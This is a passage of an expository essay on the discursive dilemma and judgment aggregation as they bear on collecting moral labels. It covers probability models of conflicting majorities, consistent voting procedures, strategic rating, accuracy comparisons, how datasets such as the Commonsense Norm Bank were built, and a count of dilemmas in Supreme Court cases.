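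For k independent premises with equal support, the conclusion has majority support only if each premise's support exceeds the k-th root of one half. This threshold is about 71% for two premises, 79% for three, 87% for five and 93% for ten. List derives these thresholds for the accuracy of raters judging premises that are all true, but the arithmetic is the same for support.

Hiring more raters helps remove contradictory labels only where a small panel has produced the conflict by chance. In the two lopsided cases it makes conflict more likely, because a larger panel reflects the majority view on each question more accurately, and those majority views are inconsistent with each other. In one of List's examples, each premise has 75% support and 55% of people accept both, so the population's majorities are consistent. A panel of three still produces a conflict 13% of the time and a panel of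 11 does so 30% of the time, but a panel of 1,001 does so less than 0.1% of the time.

### Correlated premises

The worked cases assume that a rater's view of one premise has no bearing on his view of another. List warns that his results for independent premises depend heavily on this assumption. If 65% of people accept each of two premises, the share who accept both could be as low as 30%, when everyone who rejects one accepts the other, or as high as 65%, when the same people accept both. With three raters, the probability of a conflict is 22% in the first case and zero in the second. In a large panel, the conflict disappears once more than half accept both premises, which requires a correlation of about 0.34 between views on the two premises.

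In the doctor's case, a positive correlation seems plausible. Someone who cares a great deal about patients making their own choices will tend to think both that the patient had a right to know and that nothing outweighed that right. Other pairs of premises may be negatively correlated. If a remark deserves praise exactly when it is both honest and kind, the raters who find it honest may be the most likely to find it unkind.

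The correlation can also depend on how people reach their answers. Suppose raters first decide whether the doctor did wrong and then look for grounds. To condemn him they must accept both premises, but to excuse him they need to reject only one, and many may stop there. Few raters would then reject both. In one of List's examples that fits this pattern, 33% of raters accept both premises, 33% accept only p, 33% accept only q, and 1% accept neither. The probability of a conflict is 22% with three raters, 91% with 31 and 98% with 51. These probabilities are much higher than they would be if judgments on p and q were independent, even though no individual rater would find this way of answering odd.

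### Other assumptions, other rates

Social choice theorists call the equal-likelihood assumption the "impartial culture". *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* also considers the "impartial anonymous culture", which treats all possible tallies as equally likely. A tally records how many raters hold each judgment set, but not which raters hold it. Three raters can produce 20 tallies, and only one gives a conflict, so the probability is 5% instead of 9.4%.

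The impartial anonymous culture treats all distributions of opinion as equally likely. For large panels, it gives a 12.5% probability of conflict, half the figure for the impartial culture. Let x, y and z again be the shares of raters who accept both premises, only p and only q. A conflict requires x to be below 1/2 and both y and z to be above 1/2 − x. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the possible values of y and z for a given x form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length x and an area of x²/2. Integrating this area from x = 0 to x = 1/2 gives a volume of 1/48, which is one eighth of the volume of all possible combinations of shares, 1/6.

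Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, find a much lower rate with a different model. Their agents may leave questions open. Two issues give four possible states of the world, and an agent's "theory" is the set of states he has not ruled out. Each agent starts with a random consistent theory and then averages it with the theories of agents whose views are close enough to his own. The result is inconsistent if it rules out every state. They find that this happens to an agent less than 2% of the time, and that the probability can be made arbitrarily small by adding issues or enlarging the group.

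The rate is low because each possibility belongs to 8 of the 15 consistent theories, so agents are slightly more likely to leave it open than to rule it out. If three agents take a majority vote on each of the four possibilities, they rule out all four in 60 of the 3,375 combinations of consistent theories, or 1.8%. In a large group, this slight difference is enough to keep every possibility open. People who label moral questions usually have to answer yes or no, so this model fits them less well than List's.

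If three raters are equally likely to hold any ranking of lying, theft and promise-breaking, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) give a Condorcet cycle. List models what happens as the panel grows. If each rater is slightly more likely to put one particular option first than any other, the probability of a cycle falls to zero, but if each rater is slightly more likely than not to accept each of two independent premises, the probability of a discursive dilemma rises to one. This suggests that labels comparing the severity of wrongs are less likely to contradict each other than labels giving verdicts with reasons, although List doubts that the mathematics alone can settle which paradox is more common.

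List concludes that the discursive dilemma is likely to occur under plausible conditions, since moderate support for each premise seems realistic. His only empirical evidence is an anecdote from a study of a 1990 California referendum, where fewer than 6% of the sampled voters agreed with all three results on a group of environmental proposals. He notes that this would have been an actual inconsistency only if the voters had also voted on the combination, or on something that depended on it.

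All these percentages follow from an assumed distribution of opinion. The calculations are exact, but they do not measure how many people think the doctor's patient had a right to know, or how many of those also think nothing outweighed that right. Moving a few percentage points from one judgment set to another can turn a near-certain conflict into a near-impossible one, so the rate of conflict in moral labels has to come from raters' actual answers.

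### Worst cases with noise

Some results do not require choosing a single distribution. *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022) uses smoothed analysis, which computer scientists developed to study an optimisation algorithm. An imagined adversary chooses the raters' underlying judgments, which may be correlated in any way, to make a conflict as likely as possible. Random noise, independent from rater to rater, then disturbs the answers slightly, as carelessness or a passing mood might.

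Liu and Xia prove that, under mild conditions, as the number of raters n grows, the probability of a conflict either is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed positive level.

Simple examples show how each of these can arise:

- **Zero.** With an odd number of raters, majorities never conflict if they vote only on whether reading one letter was wrong and whether reading the whole bundle was.
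- **Exponential decline.** Suppose that in the doctor's case no rater has more than a 40% chance of accepting p, whatever the adversary does. A conflict requires a majority for p, and a standard inequality due to Hoeffding puts the probability of one below 14% for 101 raters and below 1 in 20,000 for 501.
- **Decline in proportion to 1/√n.** This is typical of conflicts that need an exact tie. Suppose an even number of raters vote separately on whether an act was wrong and whether it was permissible, and ties count as "yes". Both labels come out as "yes" only if the panel splits exactly in half. If each rater is equally likely to give either verdict, this happens about 8% of the time with 100 raters and 0.8% with 10,000.
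- **No decline.** In the doctor's case, let the adversary give a third of the raters each of the judgment sets in the original table. Suppose noise replaces one judgment set in ten with a random choice from the four. Each premise then has 65% support on average and the conclusion has 32.5%, so a large panel will almost certainly produce a conflict.

More noise would not remove the conflict in the last example. Even if random answers replaced nine judgment sets in ten, each premise would still have nearly 52% support and the conclusion about 26%. Random answers pull support for the premises towards one half and support for the conclusion towards one quarter, so neither crosses 50%. Noise can therefore make a conflict less likely in a panel of a given size, but the conflict disappears as the panel grows only if the raters' underlying opinions rule it out.

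Because the adversary picks the worst case, if the probability of conflict vanishes, it vanishes for every population the adversary could have chosen. A probability that persists shows only that conflicts would persist in some such population.

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* questions one assumption behind the method.

This 2022 paper points out that models like Liu and Xia's rely on "positivity", roughly the requirement that noise give every rater some minimum chance of holding every possible judgment set, and seeks results that don't require it. Positivity is doubtful in ethics, where a rater with a firm conviction may have no real chance of answering against it. The paper also finds that noise resolves Arrow's impossibility with high probability, but leaves open whether the same is true of a slightly stronger version of the theorem.

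### Raters along a single line

A condition on how the raters' disagreements are organised can also guarantee consistency, without any probabilities. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this condition unidimensional alignment. It holds if the raters can be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The dividing point can differ from one proposition to another.

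Suppose we order five raters from most to least deferential towards doctors. The first two accept neither premise, the third accepts only that the patient had a right to know, and the last two accept both. The right to know passes by three votes to two, while "no stronger duty" and "the doctor did wrong" each fail by the same margin. The majority judgments match the middle rater's on all three propositions.

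Majority verdicts are always consistent when the number of aligned raters is odd. The supporters of any proposition occupy one end of the line, so they are a majority exactly when they include the middle rater. The majority verdicts therefore match that rater's judgments, which are consistent. With an even number, the majority accepts whatever the two middle raters both accept, and only tied questions remain unsettled. List also proves that, for aligned raters, majority voting is the only procedure that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent verdicts that are complete except for ties. The impossibility theorem he proved with Pettit does not apply here, because alignment restricts the combinations of opinions the procedure has to handle.

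The three raters in the original doctor example cannot form such a line. Each disagrees with the other two on one question: Rater 1 on whether the doctor did wrong, Rater 2 on whether he had a stronger duty, and Rater 3 on whether the patient had a right to know. Anyone who is alone on a question must stand at an end of the line, so all three raters would need an end, and there are only two.

In the doctor's case, alignment fails whenever at least one rater accepts both premises, at least one accepts only p, and at least one accepts only q. With 11 raters and equally likely judgment sets, this happens 87% of the time, but majorities conflict only 22% of the time. Alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but far from necessary, as List acknowledges. He defends it as a simple condition with a natural interpretation, in which people disagree about an issue but agree on the scale that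 describes their disagreement, such as one from most liberal to most conservative.

Moral raters might come close to this on a single controversy, such as how far doctors may decide what is good for their patients. It is less likely when people disagree about both principles and facts. In the earlier example about lying, Rater 2 doubted that the remark was a lie, and Rater 3 doubted that all lies are wrong. A person's strictness about lying has no obvious connection to how they interpret a particular joke, so a single scale is unlikely to capture both disagreements.

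The condition is less demanding in practice for two reasons. First, List notes that when questions fall into separate topics with no basic propositions in common, the raters can line up differently for each topic. Someone may be at one end on medical secrecy and in the middle on broken promises without causing inconsistency. Second, a few raters who do not fit the line may not cause a conflict. Suppose that in the doctor's case only 3% of raters accept q without p. For q to pass while the conclusion fails, between 47% and 50% must accept both premises, so those raters can cause a conflict only when the vote on the conclusion is very close.

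## Voting procedures that always return consistent verdicts

When majority verdicts contradict each other, consistent labels require another way of combining the raters' answers. List and Pettit's theorem implies that, on an agenda like the doctor's, a procedure that treats all raters alike and never produces a contradiction must either leave some questions unanswered or give up systematicity. The table shows how five such procedures handle the doctor's case, in which two of the three raters accept that the patient had a right to know, two accept that the doctor had no stronger duty, and two deny that he did wrong.

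| Procedure | Right to know (p) | No stronger duty (q) | Doctor did wrong (r) | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
| Conclusion-based | no verdict | no verdict | no | Completeness |
| Sequential: p, q, r | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
| Sequential: r, p, q | yes | no | no | Independence |
| Sequential: r, q, p | no | yes | no | Independence |
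| Closest consistent set | tie | tie | tie | Independence |
| More than two thirds | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | Completeness |

### Premises or conclusions

Under the premise-based procedure, p and q both pass, so the group finds that the doctor did wrong. Two of the three raters disagree, but their votes on r do not count. This violates independence. If Rater 2 comes to think that the patient had no right to know, p loses its majority and the group's verdict on r changes from "wrong" to "not wrong". The votes on r stay the same, because she already thought the doctor blameless.

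Premise-based voting can even contradict a unanimous panel. Three raters all judged that a woman had done something wrong with a letter, but each objected to a different act. A majority judged each act not wrong, so the procedure returns the verdict that she did nothing wrong. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* uses the same pattern of votes to illustrate this drawback.

The result also depends on which propositions count as premises. Suppose the raters agree that the patient had a right to know if and only if she had asked about her condition or had a treatment to choose. Rater 1 accepts only the first ground, Rater 2 accepts only the second, and Rater 3 accepts neither. Their views on p are the same as before. But if they vote on these two grounds instead of on p, each ground fails by two votes to one. The group then concludes that she had no right to know and that the doctor did nothing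 wrong.

The philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, describe the premise-based procedure as unstable because its verdict can depend on which propositions the group votes on. In their example, majorities reject each of four propositions, A, B, C and D, but accept both "A or B" and "C or D". A group that votes on the four propositions rejects the conclusion "(A or B) and (C or D)", while a group that votes on the two compound premises accepts it. People can usually divide a moral ground into further grounds, and the votes do not show where to stop.

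Premise-based voting also has limits. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, it is always consistent only if the agenda's premises have the median property, and always complete only if they settle every conclusion. In the hospital example with two doses and three patients, the conflict is among the premises, so the procedure does not help. In the example about lying, a majority might decide that the remark was not a lie, which leaves open whether it was wrong for some other reason.

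The conclusion-based procedure clears the doctor by two votes to one but gives up completeness, so the label doesn't show why the group thinks he did nothing wrong. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) mentions a proposal for completing its verdicts. One simple way would be to choose the premise answers that fit the conclusion and disagree with the fewest votes. In the doctor's case, this leaves a tie between denying the patient's right and affirming a stronger duty.

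### Letting earlier verdicts bind later ones

In sequential voting, the group takes the questions one at a time. If its earlier verdicts imply an answer, it adopts that answer. Otherwise, it follows the majority. Its verdicts are always consistent because it never accepts anything that its earlier verdicts rule out.

In the doctor's case, the majority is always overruled on the last question. If the group votes on p and q first, it must condemn the doctor. If it votes first on r and then on p, it clears him and affirms the patient's right, so it must conclude that he had a stronger duty to stay silent, which two raters deny. Premise-based voting is the special case of this procedure in which the group votes on all the premises first.

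The order of the votes makes no difference if the majority verdicts are consistent, because none of them can rule out another. If they conflict, whoever sets the order can choose which majority to overturn. The order may also be accidental, as it was for List and Pettit's political party, which voted in January, June and September. If someone collects moral labels in batches and makes each batch fit the earlier ones, the verdicts on whichever questions happen to come first take priority over later verdicts.

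A group could instead decide the propositions in order of majority size, starting with the largest. Suppose that of a hundred raters, 41 accept both premises, 10 accept only p and 49 accept only q. Then 90 accept q, 59 clear the doctor and 51 accept p. Under this rule, the group affirms q and clears the doctor, so it must reject p, the claim that the patient had a right to know. Premise-based voting would condemn the doctor because of a two-vote margin on p. With the three original raters, however, the majorities are all the same size, so the votes don't determine an order.

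### The closest consistent set

Another approach is to consider every consistent judgment set and choose the one that disagrees least with the raters. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the questions on which two judgment sets differ. Adding up the distances to the three raters gives these totals for the doctor's case:

| Candidate for the group | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
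|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p, not-q, not-r | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| not-p, q, not-r | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| not-p, not-q, not-r | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The question-by-question majorities have a total distance of only 3, but they are inconsistent, so they are excluded. The three sets tied at 4 are the raters' own judgment sets. Breaking the tie, whether by lot or by a fixed rule such as "condemn when in doubt", therefore means adopting one rater's entire judgment set.

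When the majorities differ in size, there is often a single winner. Reversing a majority verdict adds as many disagreements as the margin by which it passed, so the procedure restores consistency by reversing the verdicts with the smallest total margin. In the panel with 51 votes for p, 90 for q and 59 for clearing the doctor, reversing the verdict on p adds two disagreements, while condemning the doctor would add 18, so the group clears him. In the earlier panel, where 48 raters accepted everything, 26 only p and 26 only q, the majority for clearing him was the narrowest, at 52 to 48, so the procedure reverses it and the group condemns him. If the majority verdicts are already consistent, the procedure returns them unchanged.

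The total depends on how many questions address the same issue. Suppose the questionnaire asks the original three raters whether the doctor did wrong, then rewords the question and asks whether he acted wrongly. Condemning him now contradicts two majority verdicts. The total is 6 for condemning him and 5 for clearing him on either ground, so asking the question twice decides in his favour, because the lower total wins. Near-duplicate questions in a dataset would give their subject extra weight in the same way.

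Camps and colleagues propose another method that uses all the votes together. It treats each vote share as a degree of belief and raises it where the connecting rule requires, so that a proposition is believed at least as much as the least believed of the propositions that jointly imply it. In the panel of a hundred, "no stronger duty" (90%) and "the doctor did nothing wrong" (59%) together imply that the patient had no right to know, so belief in "no right to know" rises from 49% to 59%. That exceeds the 51% belief that she had the right, so the group concludes that she did not. With the original three raters, the same calculation raises all three propositions and their negations to two thirds, so this method leaves every question undecided, while the closest-set procedure produces a tie.

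Finding the closest set can take a lot of computation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, by Endriss, Grandi and Porello, gives each proposition a variable that is 1 if the group accepts it and 0 if not, and turns the connecting rule into a set of inequalities. For the doctor, these are r ≤ p, r ≤ q and p + q ≤ r + 1. The task is then to find values that satisfy the inequalities and minimise the total distance.

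Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. Their proof uses a known hard problem, finding the ranking that disagrees least with a set of voters' rankings. Raters who rank twenty wrongs by severity, for example, have more than two billion billion possible rankings. The proof also uses the effect of duplicate questions, adding so many copies of the rules of ranking that breaking one could never reduce the total disagreement.

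These results concern the worst case. The doctor's agenda has only four candidates, and even an agenda built from 20 basic yes-or-no questions has about a million. If a dataset contains many separate groups of connected questions, one can find the closest set for one group at a time, because the distances add up. The paper also suggests that heuristics for the ranking problem may work acceptably in practice.

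### Supermajorities

Supermajority voting keeps independence but gives up completeness. The group accepts a proposition only if enough raters accept it, and gives no verdict if neither the proposition nor its negation has enough support. Mongin remarks that one would expect low thresholds to produce inconsistency and high ones to produce incompleteness.

The threshold needed to guarantee consistent verdicts depends on the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. Suppose no such set has more than k members, and the group accepts only propositions with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Just as any two majorities share a rater, any k of these supermajorities share a rater, so the group can accept every member of a minimally inconsistent set only if some rater does too. The group's verdicts are therefore consistent whenever every rater's verdicts are.

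1. Fewer than 1/k of the raters reject any one accepted proposition.
2. For any k accepted propositions, the raters who reject at least one of them therefore make up less than k × 1/k, or less than the whole panel.
3. At least one rater accepts all k of them. Raters are consistent, so those k propositions can all be true together.
4. If the accepted propositions were inconsistent, they would contain a minimally inconsistent set of at most k members, which step 3 rules out.

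The threshold is one half for k = 2, which is ordinary majority voting, and two thirds for k = 3, as in the doctor's case. No lower threshold works for panels of every size, because k raters can each reject a different member of the set, which gives every member exactly (k − 1)/k of the votes. The doctor's three raters do this, so the contradiction would return if the rule required *at least* two thirds instead of *more than* two thirds.

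The drawback is that many questions go unanswered. With a two-thirds threshold, the group reaches no verdict when it divides more evenly than two to one, as it often does on contested moral questions. If every combination of judgments in the doctor's case is equally likely, a large panel divides almost evenly on each premise, but about 75% of its members think he did nothing wrong. The panel therefore reaches no verdict on either premise but finds that he did nothing wrong, as it would under the conclusion-based procedure.

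The threshold also rises with the number of premises. In the case of the patient's consent to an operation, the five premises and the denial of the conclusion form a minimally inconsistent set of six, so the threshold is five sixths, or about 83%. If 85% of people accept each premise independently, a large panel will probably accept all five. But about 56% deny that the consent was valid, so neither answer to that question reaches the threshold, and the group gives no verdict on it despite accepting premises that imply the consent was valid. Adding that conclusion would not create a contradiction, but the label would then go against the opinion of most raters, as it would under premise-based voting.

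Finding k can also be difficult. Endriss, Grandi and Porello show that even deciding whether k = 2, known as the median property, is in general harder than the problems in NP, on standard assumptions. Someone who cannot find k can use the number of questions as an upper limit, since a larger set would have to contain some proposition along with its negation. The resulting threshold is safe but may be very high, such as 98% for 50 questions.

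### Strategic answers

Some raters may give answers they do not believe in order to influence the outcome. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* assumes that a rater wants the group's judgment set to be as close as possible to his own, again by Hamming distance. It reports a theorem of Dietrich and List that raters never gain by lying if and only if the procedure satisfies independence (each verdict depends only on the votes on that question) and extra votes for a proposition never harm its chances.

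Majority and supermajority voting pass this test, but the procedures that give up independence so that they can always answer every question in the doctor's case fail it. Together with the dictatorship theorem, this means that on a densely connected agenda, only a dictatorship can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts, respect unanimity and never reward lying.

Under premise-based voting, Rater 2 can get the doctor acquitted by denying that the patient had a right to know, even though she believes the patient had one. By the Hamming measure she gains nothing, because she disagrees with the group on q and r if she answers honestly and on p and q if she lies. She benefits only if she cares more about the verdict on the doctor than about the reasons. If Rater 3 also denies both premises, the group will declare that the patient had no right to know and that the doctor had a stronger duty,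 although two of the three raters privately reject each claim. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that conclusion-based voting does not offer this opportunity to benefit from lying.

A rater may find it hard to work out which lie would succeed. Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove that this problem is NP-complete for premise-based voting. In their proof, two raters disagree about most of the premises, so the third rater's answers decide those. She wants the group to accept a conclusion that depends on a logical formula, and she can succeed only by finding answers that make the formula true. Finding such answers is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

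The result gives little protection in simple cases. It assumes that a manipulator knows how everyone else voted, and with two premises she would need to try only four combinations of answers. The paper warns against reading too much into worst-case results of this kind. Hiding the raters' answers from one another may protect moral labels better, though a group that coordinates its answers could still get around this.

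### Which procedure is right more often

The comparison so far has not assumed that the questions have correct answers. If they do, the procedures can also be compared by how likely each is to reach them. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to compare the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures in this way. In their model, every rater has the same chance of judging each premise correctly, whether the premise is true or false. The raters judge independently of one another, and a rater who judges one premise correctly is no more or less likely to judge the other correctly.

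If three raters are each independently right about a premise 60% of the time, the majority is right about it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Suppose both premises are true, so the doctor did wrong. Premise-based voting gives the correct verdict only if the majority is right about both, which has probability 0.648², or 0.42. Under conclusion-based voting, each rater condemns the doctor only if he accepts both premises, which has probability 0.6², or 0.36. The chance that at least two of the three do so is 0.36³ + 3 × 0.36² × 0.64, or 0.30. A single rater would be right with probability 0.36, which is better than the panel does under conclusion-based voting.

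Now suppose both premises are false. Premise-based voting is wrong only if the majority is mistaken about both, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.352², or 0.88. An individual rater is wrong only if he mistakenly accepts both premises, so he is right with probability 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. A majority vote on the conclusion is then right with probability 0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16, or 0.93.

| Premises that are true | Premise-based, 3 raters | Conclusion-based, 3 raters | Premise-based, 101 raters | Conclusion-based, 101 raters |
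|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.96 | under 0.01 |
| One | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.93 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

If each premise is independently as likely to be true as false, the conclusion-based procedure is slightly more likely to be correct with three raters (0.73 to 0.71). With 101 raters, the premise-based procedure is far more likely to be correct (0.98 to 0.75). The conclusion-based procedure reaches 0.75 because it clears the doctor almost every time, which is correct in three of the four equally likely situations.

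Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is better in most cases, but the conclusion-based one can do better when the panel is small, the raters are not very reliable, and the premises are unlikely to be true. With three raters who are right 60% of the time, the premise-based procedure is more accurate only if each premise has more than about a 62% chance of being true.

List derived reliability thresholds that rise with the number of premises. If raters fall below them, a large panel voting directly on a true conclusion will almost certainly reject it. Voting on the premises avoids this as long as each rater is right more than half the time.

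The two procedures make different kinds of mistakes, which overall accuracy doesn't show. When the doctor did wrong, three raters voting on the conclusion miss it 70% of the time, compared with 58% for premise-based voting. But when both premises are false, premise-based voting wrongly condemns him 12% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how to weigh the two kinds of error. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) uses ROC analysis, a standard way of comparing correct detections with false alarms. Someone collecting labels to warn people about possible wrongdoing might accept more false alarms than someone collecting them to punish it.

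### Right for the wrong reasons

A group can reach the correct conclusion while being wrong about a premise. Suppose the patient had no right to know, and the doctor also had a stronger duty to stay silent. If a majority wrongly thinks the patient had a right to know but correctly thinks the doctor had a stronger duty, the group will rightly clear him.

This kind of luck is possible only when the conclusion is false. Under the connecting rule, a true conclusion means that both premises are true, and the group can reach it only by accepting both. When both premises are false, three of the four possible pairs of verdicts on them lead to the correct conclusion, but only one of those pairs is correct on both premises.

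For three raters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that the majority is right about both premises is 0.42, whichever premises are true. When both are false, the premise-based procedure's success rate of 0.88 therefore includes 0.46 from cases where the group is wrong about at least one premise. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Bovens and Rabinowicz count the group as right for the right reasons only if a majority of raters are each right about both premises. This has probability 0.30, again whichever premises are true.

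By this standard, the premise-based procedure is always at least as good, because if most raters are right about both premises, the majority on each premise is also right. The majority on each premise can also be right when most raters are wrong about at least one. For instance, if both premises are true in the original doctor example, the majorities on p and q are correct, but only Rater 1 is right about both.

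Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, extend this comparison to several other procedures. They find that, under certain conditions they consider reasonable, the premise-based procedure is best at getting both the decision and the reasons right. They also note that it is not always easy to put into practice. Someone assembling moral labels would have to identify the relevant premises in advance and persuade raters to judge each one on its merits.

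How much the reasons matter depends on what the labels are for. If the labels only need to record whether an act was wrong, a correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons is as useful as any other. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that on the reliabilist theory of knowledge, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. A reliabilist might therefore prefer the conclusion-based procedure when it is more reliable. But someone who uses the labels to learn what makes acts wrong needs the premises to be correct too.

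The conclusion-based procedure also makes it harder to see whether raters used the agreed standard. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether premise-based voting has an advantage when voters might ignore a criterion or add concerns of their own. A rater who dislikes the doctor can vote for condemnation without saying which premises he accepts. Voting on each premise requires him to give specific answers, though he can still answer dishonestly.

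### If moral questions have no correct answers

Someone who doubts that moral questions have correct answers cannot read 0.42 and 0.30 as rates of moral accuracy, but can use the same arithmetic to measure how well a panel represents a larger population. Suppose 60% of people accept each premise independently. The population would condemn the doctor by premise-based voting, and a random panel of three would reach the same verdict with probability 0.42. But only 36% of people accept both premises, so the population would clear him by conclusion-based voting, and a panel of three would agree with probability 0.70. These figures measure agreement with opposite verdicts, so they cannot be used to decide which verdict the panel ought to reproduce or which procedure is better.

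List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe a long-running debate about whether political outcomes should be right or fair, and note that one can defend democracy on either ground or both. Someone who cares only about fairness might prefer the conclusion-based procedure because it follows most people's final opinion. The premise-based procedure also has an advantage that does not depend on correct answers. Bovens and Rabinowicz, following Pettit, observe that it puts the group's reasons on public record, where people can challenge them.

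Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some contexts the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they think this is often the wrong way to understand a vote, because the losing side may accept the procedure and still believe the group made a mistake. If such a belief can be justified, it makes sense to ask how accurate the procedure is. A sceptic could reply that people also disagree sincerely about matters of taste.

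Even a sceptic about moral truth can apply the accuracy results to factual premises. For example, there is a correct answer to whether the patient asked for her diagnosis, whatever one thinks about her right to hear it. The jury theorem supports majority votes on such facts when its assumptions hold, but a sceptic can't use it to choose between ways of combining the remaining moral judgments.

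## What records of human moral verdicts show

The choice between voting procedures matters in practice only if majority moral verdicts conflict with one another, and only people's actual answers can show how often they do.

### What a direct test needs

To look for a discursive dilemma in the doctor's case, a researcher would need to ask the same people whether the patient had a right to know, whether the doctor had a stronger duty, and whether he did wrong. The record would have to link each person's three answers, by name or code number. The researcher would also have to know that the raters accept the rule connecting the first two answers to the third, either by asking them or by choosing questions that logic alone connects.

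Majority labels alone are not enough to identify a discursive dilemma. The row "yes, yes, no" could come from the three consistent raters in the original example, or from three raters who each answered "yes, yes, no" and so contradicted themselves. Only the first case is a discursive dilemma, because in the second the majority vote just reproduces a contradiction already present in each rater's answers.

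Vote shares alone reveal inconsistent raters only in extreme cases. If 80% of raters accept p and 80% accept q, at least 60% accept both, so if only 50% accept r, at least 10% have broken the rule connecting p and q to r. But if the shares are 65%, 65% and 40%, every rater may be consistent, or a quarter or more may not be, depending on how many accept both p and q. If different people answer each question, a contradiction may reflect only who was on each panel.

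A few hundred sets of connected questions would be enough for a rough estimate of how often conflicts occur. If all four judgment sets in the doctor's case were equally likely, panels of three would produce about 28 conflicts in 300 cases. If 300 randomly chosen cases produced none, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no conflicts in 300 cases only about 5% of the time.

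### How the moral datasets were built

The best-known collection of moral labels is the Commonsense Norm Bank, which its developers used to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) lists the five earlier datasets that went into the Norm Bank and describes what each set of annotators did.

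| Dataset | What annotators did | Connected questions |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Labelled "clear cut" scenarios as ethical or unethical under one of five schools of thought | One verdict per scenario |
| Scruples | Chose the less ethical of two actions | Only where three or more actions are all compared with one another |
| Social Chemistry | Supplied rules of thumb, each with an action and a judgment on it | A norm and a verdict, but no vote on whether the norm covers the action |
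| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judged whether posts were offensive, meant to offend or sexual, and whom they targeted | Several questions per post, with no strict logical link |
| Moral Stories | Wrote short stories containing a "moral" and an "immoral" action | The writing task fixes the verdicts |

As described, none of the five collects a verdict, its grounds and the rule connecting them from the same people. The Social Bias Inference Corpus comes closest in form, because annotators answered several questions about each post. But a post can offend unintentionally, and an attempt to offend can fail, so every combination of answers about offensiveness and intent is possible. Majorities on those two questions therefore can't contradict each other.

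Social Chemistry, like the earlier example about lying, mixes general norms with verdicts on particular actions. That example also needed a vote on whether the remark was a lie. Without a similar vote, a norm against lying and a lenient verdict on a remark may be compatible, especially since the norms are only rules of thumb.

ETHICS is limited in a different way, because it consists of clear cases. If more than 75% of a panel accepts each of two premises, more than half must accept both, so a conclusion that follows from the two will also win a majority. ETHICS would therefore contain few dilemmas with two premises even if it recorded every premise, and it could not show how often they occur on questions that divide people.

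Each entry in the Norm Bank pairs a description of a situation with an annotator's written judgment, without identifying the annotator or linking the situation to any other. Talat and colleagues don't report how many people judged each item in the source datasets, or whether those datasets keep each person's answers together. They report that the judgments came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and that the workers overwhelmingly identify as white and American where demographic information exists. Even a complete count from such a group might not hold for a more varied one.

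Two labels in the Norm Bank that seem to conflict may be answers to different kinds of question, so a researcher searching for contradictions would also have to check that the labels use words in the same sense. Talat and colleagues point out that "should I do my homework?" can be about one's desires, one's goals or the rules, and that only the last could count as an ethical question. They also found judgments that were not moral, such as the verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy.

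### A count from the Supreme Court

Talat and colleagues do not count discursive dilemmas in moral labels, and the experiments and Reddit analysis described below include no such count either. The nearest available count is of court decisions. Hitt's 2014 doctoral dissertation identified 146 dilemmas among United States Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 2010, according to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, an undated draft on whether courts have minds of their own.

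Hitt started with cases in which no opinion had the support of a majority of the justices. He kept those that raised several legal issues or in which the winning side did not follow the usual left-to-right order of the justices. The second criterion makes sense because List proved that majorities are consistent when voters line up on a single scale. This left 155 decisions, which Hitt narrowed to 146 after reading them.

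One of these dilemmas is *Tidewater* (1949), in which the Court upheld a law allowing residents of the District of Columbia to sue people from other states in federal court. The five votes came from two groups of justices with different reasons. According to the draft, later courts disagreed about how to read the case, with some following the votes on the issues and others following the outcome.

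The 146 cases show that dilemmas occur among real people who give reasons for their verdicts. They can't be used to estimate how often dilemmas occur in moral labels, because Supreme Court cases are unusually hard and Hitt looked only at decisions that had already split the majority. Hitt also acknowledges that the justices may not have stated their real views. Some of the cases count as dilemmas because no reason has majority support when some justices are silent, which makes the collective view incomplete rather than contradictory.

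The draft's search suggests that automatic counting would be difficult. The search was for a narrower type of case, in which a majority agrees on a reason for the decision but not on what supports that reason. OpenAI's o3, a language model, identified 24 candidates, but a check by hand confirmed only 15. Those 15 included four of the five cases of this type on Hitt's list, so the model also missed one.

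### How people settle the conflict

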